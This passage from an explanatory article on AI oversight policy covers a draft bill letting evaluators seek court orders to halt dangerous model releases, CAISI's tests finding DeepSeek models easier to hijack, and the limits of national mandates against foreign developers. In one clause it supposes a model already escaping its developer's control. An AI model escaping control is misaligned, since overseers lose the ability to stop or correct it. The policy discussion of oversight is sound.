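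Lawmakers also have to decide who can stop a dangerous model. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours, and the department would then ask a federal judge to halt the release. The danger would have to threaten at least $1 billion in damage or kill or injure more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A judge could protect developers from the arbitrary decisions that Hyperdimensional describes, but might act too slowly if a model were already escaping its developer's control. Anthropic would also let developers pay their evaluators as long as this did not affect the evaluators' independence, but it would be hard to prove whether it did. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself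 because he thinks outside audits are not enough.

Foreign developers are the hardest to reach. The United States could bar a foreign company from selling its models there, but it cannot make a laboratory in Beijing admit evaluators. Officials can at least test open-weight models without the developer's permission. In 2025, CAISI downloaded several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them much easier to hijack than leading American models. But it couldn't examine how DeepSeek had trained them or recall the copies already in use.

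Amodei would block exports of advanced chips to China so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Trump, by contrast, cites competition with China as a reason for lighter rules. The Finnish foreign ministry says nearly 30 countries have backed a call for independent evaluations, but their support does not oblige developers in those countries to accept any.

A national mandate could still do a lot of good if the developers outside it were well behind, or if the only one outside it had no close rival, as in Gan's model when two of three laboratories are bound. China has several strong developers that compete with each other, so they might go on racing even if every American company slowed down.
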